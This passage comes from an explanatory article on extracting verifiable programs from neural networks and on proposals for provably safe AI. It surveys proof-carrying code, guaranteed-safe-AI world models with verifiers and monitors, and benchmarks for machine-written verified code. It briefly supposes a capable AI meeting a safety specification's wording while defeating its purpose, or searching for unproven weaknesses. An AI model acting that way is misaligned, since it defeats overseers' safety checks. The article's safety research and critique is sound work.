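The other procedure uses a Softmax DFST, a version in which every column of A, B and C contains probabilities. A column of A[x], for example, gives the probability of each possible next state. After normal training, the researchers trained the network for another 5,000 updates with this penalty on each column:

```
penalty = 1 − (sum of the squared probabilities)
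```

The penalty is 0 when one option has all the probability and 0.5 when two options are equally likely. Raising its weight from 0.00001 to 100,000 during these updates pushed nearly all the probability onto one option in every column. Choosing the most likely option in each column then gives a finite state machine.

This procedure produced machines only for the binary tasks and the universal controller, because Softmax DFSTs failed to learn even small sets of decimal examples. The two procedures produced eight machines in total.

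### Eight proofs

The extracted machines have more states than the experts, so the proofs can't simply match their tables row by row:

| Task | States in the expert | States from clustering | States from the Softmax DFST | Local checks in the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 11 | 22 | 17 | 50 and 52 |
| Decimal addition | 19 | 52 | none | 266 |
| Binary multiplication | 32 | 61 | 52 | 130 and 201 |
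| Decimal multiplication | 108 | 182 | none | 1,509 |
| Universal controller | 15 | 44 | 28 | 160 and 162 |

Each proof divides the computation into phases. Binary addition has 27, such as scanning for the separator or propagating a carry. A phase pairs one state of the expert with one or more states of the extracted machine. For every symbol that can occur in a phase, a local check confirms that both machines write the same symbol, make the same move, and enter states that share a phase. The machines also start in states that share a phase, so by induction they act identically for as long as they run.

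A machine extracted by clustering has no rule for combinations of state and symbol that never came up, so the proof must also show that they never will. The proof for addition uses the invariant that, after the expert has processed k digits of the second number, the top row of the grid holds the first number plus the value of those digits, and the row below contains only the marker. This invariant also proves that the final result is the correct sum, which the theorem establishes in addition to showing that one machine copies another.

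The universal machine extracted by clustering has no rule for a blank at the start, so its theorem excludes empty inputs. The machine extracted from the Softmax DFST can handle them.

GPT-6 Astra wrote all eight proofs, and the researchers checked the arguments. Small programs check the table entries, but the inductions are ordinary written mathematics. The proofs are therefore less automated than the one in Dafny, although they cover far more.

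### What a proof about the networks would need

The eight proofs are about the extracted machines. Papazov and colleagues can extend them to the trained networks only under additional assumptions, which they support with experiments but don't prove.

The clustering step relies on the assumption that no further run of the network would change the extracted machine, however long the input. The evidence for this is that the machine stopped changing after enough runs. For binary addition, it stopped at run 4 of 100, which is reassuring. The evidence is weaker for decimal multiplication, where the machine stopped changing only at run 1,870 of 2,000.

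For the Softmax DFSTs, they assume that the hidden state always stays close to the exact state of the extracted machine, with a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. The condition is:

```
ε + 2ρ < μ
```

Here ε is the largest total deviation of the hidden state, ρ is the largest rounding error in any score, and μ is the smallest lead of the correct action's score over any other when the hidden state is exact. The deviation can reduce that lead by at most ε, and rounding can shift each of the two scores being compared by up to ρ. If the condition holds at every step, the correct action always has the highest score.

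For both arithmetic tasks, the most likely option in every column has a final probability above 1 − 1.2 × 10^−7. But if the correct state lost 1.2 × 10^−7 of its probability at every step and regained none, it would keep only about 0.25% after the 50 million actions of the longest addition. It probably regains some, because different states can lead to the same next state, but a proof would have to show that it always regains enough.

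Rounding every probability to 0 or 1 would remove the leak. The rounded network would be the extracted machine written as matrices, so the existing proof would apply to it, but it would differ slightly from the trained network.

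## Could this lead to replacing neural networks with verified software?

MIPS is a small part of a much larger plan. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose using neural networks to discover algorithms but not to run them. Automatic tools would turn what a network has learned into ordinary code and prove that code safe, and the code would then replace the network. Max Tegmark is also an author of the MIPS paper, *Opening the AI Black Box*, whose preprint cites the proposal in discussing whether interpretability can be fully automated.

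### Learn with a network, run a program

The proposal assumes that neural networks have an advantage over ordinary software during learning but not afterward. Gradient descent guides a network's training, while a search through Python programs has no such guide. After training, the network is only one way of carrying out a computation, and ordinary software can run just as fast on the same chips. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore expect no loss of performance from replacing the network, provided the software does what the network did.

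They want the software to be proof-carrying code, which comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. Such proofs can be very hard to find but are easy to check. One checker that can handle any proof in mainstream mathematics is only 300 lines of Python. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write both the code and the proof, as long as they trusted the specification and the checker. In the last stage of the plan, computer chips would run only code that has a suitable proof.

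Proofs for large programs would need to be broken into parts. If a proof is a string of 40 zeros and ones, there are about a trillion candidates to search. If it splits into two independent halves of 20 digits each, there are only about two million.

The paper's subtitle calls this "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas). The argument is that a computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a hostile AI may find. The logic is correct. A property that always holds does have a proof, but it may be only a list of every case, and that list may be far too long to write down. Failing to find a proof therefore doesn't show that a system is unsafe.

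### How much of the plan has MIPS carried out?

Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work on proof-carrying code into four steps. The MIPS adder went through all of them, but only partly automatically:

| Step | What happened with the adder |
|---|---|
| Discover the algorithm | Training did this automatically |
| Write the specification | People did this |
| Produce code that meets it | MIPS wrote the Python, and people translated it into Dafny |
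| Prove that it does | People supplied the invariants, and Dafny checked them |

(The proposal wants people to stay in charge of the specification, so that step isn't a shortcoming.)

The first and third steps worked for 32 tasks, and the fourth worked for one. The adder's network has only 33 weights and biases. None of the programs replaced a network that anyone was using. MIPS does not cover the hardware stage.

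The journal version of *Opening the AI Black Box* proposes turning AI models into programs that can be formally verified, and presents MIPS only as a proof of concept. The preprint called the work a "modest first step".

### Guaranteed safety without extraction

A later proposal keeps the proofs but doesn't need the extraction. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper whose 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, ask for three things:

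- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification in that world model, or at least puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't

The AI can be built by any method and can be a black box, because the verifier can check each of its outputs instead of its inner workings. A self-driving car, for example, could have a planner that nobody understands, a monitor that checks whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and a simpler backup system that takes over when they don't.

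The adder needs no world model because its specification only relates outputs to inputs, but a specification about collisions needs one to connect the program's outputs to what happens on the road.

Dalrymple and colleagues mention extraction as a complementary approach. Verified software could replace a whole network or one important module, and either a language model or a tool like MIPS could produce the code. Replacing only a module seems much more realistic, because a module can have a narrow job that someone can specify.

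### Does every ability have a short program?

Any trained network is already a program. Copying its weights and arithmetic into a Python file would reproduce it exactly. Extraction is only useful if a much simpler program exists, and for many abilities there may not be one. A language model has learned which river flows through which city, how people write complaints and what thousands of slang words mean. Much of this could be a huge collection of separate facts and exceptions.

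Verification can work on a long program because a computer checks the proof, but the proof has to exploit some structure or it becomes a list of cases. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* accepts that a lookup table can be the best available explanation of a network that has memorised facts. That explanation would be correct, but it would help very little in proving anything about new inputs.

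Tegmark and Omohundro agreed that the inner workings of language models look far too messy to verify easily, which is why they wanted to replace the models. They were optimistic about extracting the models' knowledge, because researchers had found circuits that recur across language models and had sometimes been able to break a model into modules. They also expected powerful AI to take over the interpretability work.

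The evidence so far comes from tiny networks. MIPS never succeeded on a network with ReLUs and more than two hidden numbers, and nobody has fully explained the 432-weight network in AlgZoo. *Opening the AI Black Box* lists transformers, decimal variables and much larger networks as future work, and says the same techniques can apply to other architectures. The Discrete Transformer only partly supports that claim, because its designers built it so that programs could be extracted from it.

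There is also a commercial objection. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds welcomes the use of AI to build verified tools, but says they are no substitute for work on AI safety and that building them instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. We can't answer this objection by claiming that verified software would perform just as well, because that assumes the extraction has already succeeded.

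### Can anyone specify "safe"?

The adder's specification requires the output to equal the sum. There is no comparable specification for "causes no harm", and a rough substitute can be dangerous because a capable system may satisfy the substitute's wording but defeat its purpose.

Tegmark and Omohundro would start with properties that are easier to state, for example that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues give the further examples of DNA synthesizers that can't produce listed pathogens and AI chips that can be turned off remotely. They also suggest using AI to propose specifications and find cases where two proposed specifications conflict.

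In a comment on Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro argues that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary software, because they can design systems with verification in mind. Another commenter replied that some properties still could not be verified. It is feasible to prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, because that is a fact about the program, but much harder to prove that it never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server. That proof would have to cover every system the program might affect, including flaws nobody has discovered.

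Someone in the same discussion asked whether one could prove that something like a human brain would always act safely. Omohundro answered that the focus was on protecting infrastructure with sound cryptography, software without security holes, and hardware that doesn't leak secrets. That is sensible but more modest than the goal in the original paper, which was to prove that an AGI never lies or invents bioweapons.

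### The gap between the model and the world

Even with a perfect specification, a proof covers only the world model. Dickson points out that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that engineers already know this limit. For the Perseverance Mars rover, engineers used formal verification to rule out design errors in part of the landing computer, but the proof didn't cover a defective transistor or the landing itself.

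Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be incomplete and still be correct. For example, it can give a correct upper limit of 50 degrees for a machine's temperature without predicting the exact temperature. Such a model deliberately allows for more possibilities than will occur, so a proof that covers all of them also covers the real one. If measurements fall outside the predicted range, a monitor can switch the system to a safer mode.

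Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating an entire human body, which is far out of reach. Ammann suggests checking only whether any of the virus's proteins could get it into a human cell by interacting with proteins on the cell's surface. If none could, the virus can't infect anyone. This test wouldn't need a simulated body, but it is still well beyond current biology and would also reject some useful gene therapies. It covers only infection, so a gene for a toxin would need a separate rule.

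Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for an imperfect world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan that is proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least:

```
(1 − ε)^n
```

With ε = 0.001, this guarantees about a 99% chance of staying safe over 10 steps but only 37% over 1,000. So short guarantees that are constantly renewed are much more plausible than a single proof of permanent safety.

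They also argue that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that with a world model those assumptions are at least written down. This is a good reason to prefer an explicit model to a hidden one, but it doesn't make the model accurate. Attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

People are the hardest part to model. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone could construct a safe overestimate of human psychology. Ammann doesn't think the approach is promising for chatbots but recommends it for areas such as power grids and supply chains, where the science is better understood.

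### Proving things about the network itself

Researchers can also use interpretability to prove things about a network without replacing it. As ARC describes, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a small transformer to find the largest number in a list, then wrote several proofs of lower bounds on its accuracy.

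The longest proof consists of running the network on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy. For lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each, that would take 16.8 million runs, and every extra number would multiply the work by 64. The shortest proof shows only that the accuracy is at least 0%. For proofs between these extremes, the researchers used what they understood about the network to skip cases. The better they understood it, the shorter the proof could be for the same result.

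A Boolean circuit from the ARC article shows why understanding helps. The circuit has eight inputs and always outputs TRUE. Checking this by brute force takes 256 cases. But the lower half of the circuit is the exact negation of the upper half, and the last gate is an OR, so one half is always true. ARC counts 23 yes-or-no observations about the gates in this explanation, which replace all 256 cases.

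Trained networks are rarely so neat. Suppose 1,000 small side effects each change a score by 0.01, up or down. If their directions are unrelated, they mostly cancel out, and the total is typically about 0.3. But a proof has to allow for all of them going the same way, which gives 10, unless it can rule that out. If the right answer leads by 2, the network is almost certainly correct, but the proof fails. In the transformer experiment, the guaranteed accuracy likewise fell as the proofs got shorter.

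ARC concludes that provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks in the long term. It prefers heuristic explanations, which assume that effects are unrelated until someone points out a connection. For the same small transformer, heuristic explanations gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did, but someone may later find a connection that changes the estimate. Losing the guarantee of a proof would be serious for Tegmark and Omohundro, who want protection against an AI that actively looks for such overlooked weaknesses.

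Extraction avoids the problem by rounding the small errors away, but then the proof is only about the program.

### Letting a language model write the code and the proof

The biggest change since 2023 is that language models have become good at writing verified code. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, call this vericoding in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025). A model receives a formal specification and must produce a program and a proof that a checker accepts.

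Their example task happens to be the addition of bit strings, lowest bit first, just as in MIPS. The specification defines the value of a bit string as its first bit plus twice the value of the rest, and then requires this:

```
value(result) = value(first string) + value(second string)
```

The strings can have any length, whereas the MIPS proof covers only ten bits. The task belongs to a group on arithmetic with large numbers, which was the hardest group in two of the three languages:

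| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models | Large-number tasks solved by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% | 82% | 48% |
| Verus (for Rust code) | 31% | 44% | 5% |
| Lean | 18% | 27% | 13% |

These results are from September 2025, and each model usually had only five attempts. Bursuc and colleagues also repeated an older test called DafnyBench, which gives the model a finished program and asks it to supply missing hints such as loop invariants. The best model's score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89%, and about 96% of the tasks were solved by at least one model. People had to do this part by hand for the MIPS adder. But verification can also require repairing faulty specifications or proofs within a larger code base, which DafnyBench doesn't fully test, as *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026)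 points out.

Starting from an ordinary description is harder, because the model also has to write the specification. *VeriContest* (2026) tested this on programming-contest problems. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of them, correct specifications for 57% and, when given the specification and the code, correct proofs for 14%. It got all three right together on 6.8%. Multiplying the three separate rates gives 7.7%, so they roughly explain the low total, which is mainly due to the proofs.

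Better procedures help a lot. *WybeCoder* (2026) combines automatic provers with Lean, which raised its score on one benchmark from 15% to 55% with a small computing budget. It also produced a verified version of Heapsort, a standard sorting algorithm. In *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026), feedback from the verifier raised the success rate from 44% to 80% on one set of tasks and from about 6% to between 44% and 59% on two others. Some of these tests used models that newer ones have overtaken, so the best current systems would probably score higher.

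### A verified program can still be wrong

High scores can also be misleading, because the checker accepts any program that meets its specification, including an empty one. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an existing method with Claude Opus 4.7. The Dafny verifier accepted 99.1% of its programs on a set of simple coding tasks. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so the verifier had checked that they were well formed and would finish, and not that their answers were right. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification. (This last figure is a little harsh, since a postcondition can be meaningful without such a reference.)

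They also describe a program that is supposed to find the largest number in a list, but its specification only requires the answer to be at least zero. The verifier accepts the program even though it returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7. In their own system, which always links the proof to a specification, 11% to 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests.

Bursuc and colleagues found a similar problem in specifications that other people or models had prepared. They inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations.

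Extraction would not prevent any of this. A program extracted by MIPS needs a specification as much as one written by a language model does, and a faulty program from either source would pass a weak specification.

### What is left for extraction?

If someone can write a complete specification, there is now little reason to train a network and extract its algorithm. A language model can write the program directly, and a proof that the program meets the specification makes it unnecessary to trust the model. This applies to the adder and nearly all of the MIPS benchmark tasks, which have short, exact definitions.

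Extraction makes more sense when people have data but don't know the rule. They usually don't have a complete specification either, so they can't prove that the extracted program is correct in every respect. They can still read it, test it and prove narrower properties, such as that a controller never exceeds a certain speed. The one-line rule for balancing a pole on a cart, described earlier, is a good candidate for this kind of proof. People can state that the pole must not fall without knowing the best way to push the cart, and a rule with four coefficients is far easier to analyze than a large network.

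Tegmark and Omohundro also wanted extraction because they worried that an AI might have to reach human level before it could put all of its own knowledge into code, which could be too late for safety. A separate tool with access to the weights wouldn't depend on the AI's ability to explain itself. Language models have since learned to write a great deal of verified code, but that doesn't mean they can write down everything they know. The programs they write also don't reveal what their own weights compute, so anyone who keeps using the network still needs a way to inspect it.
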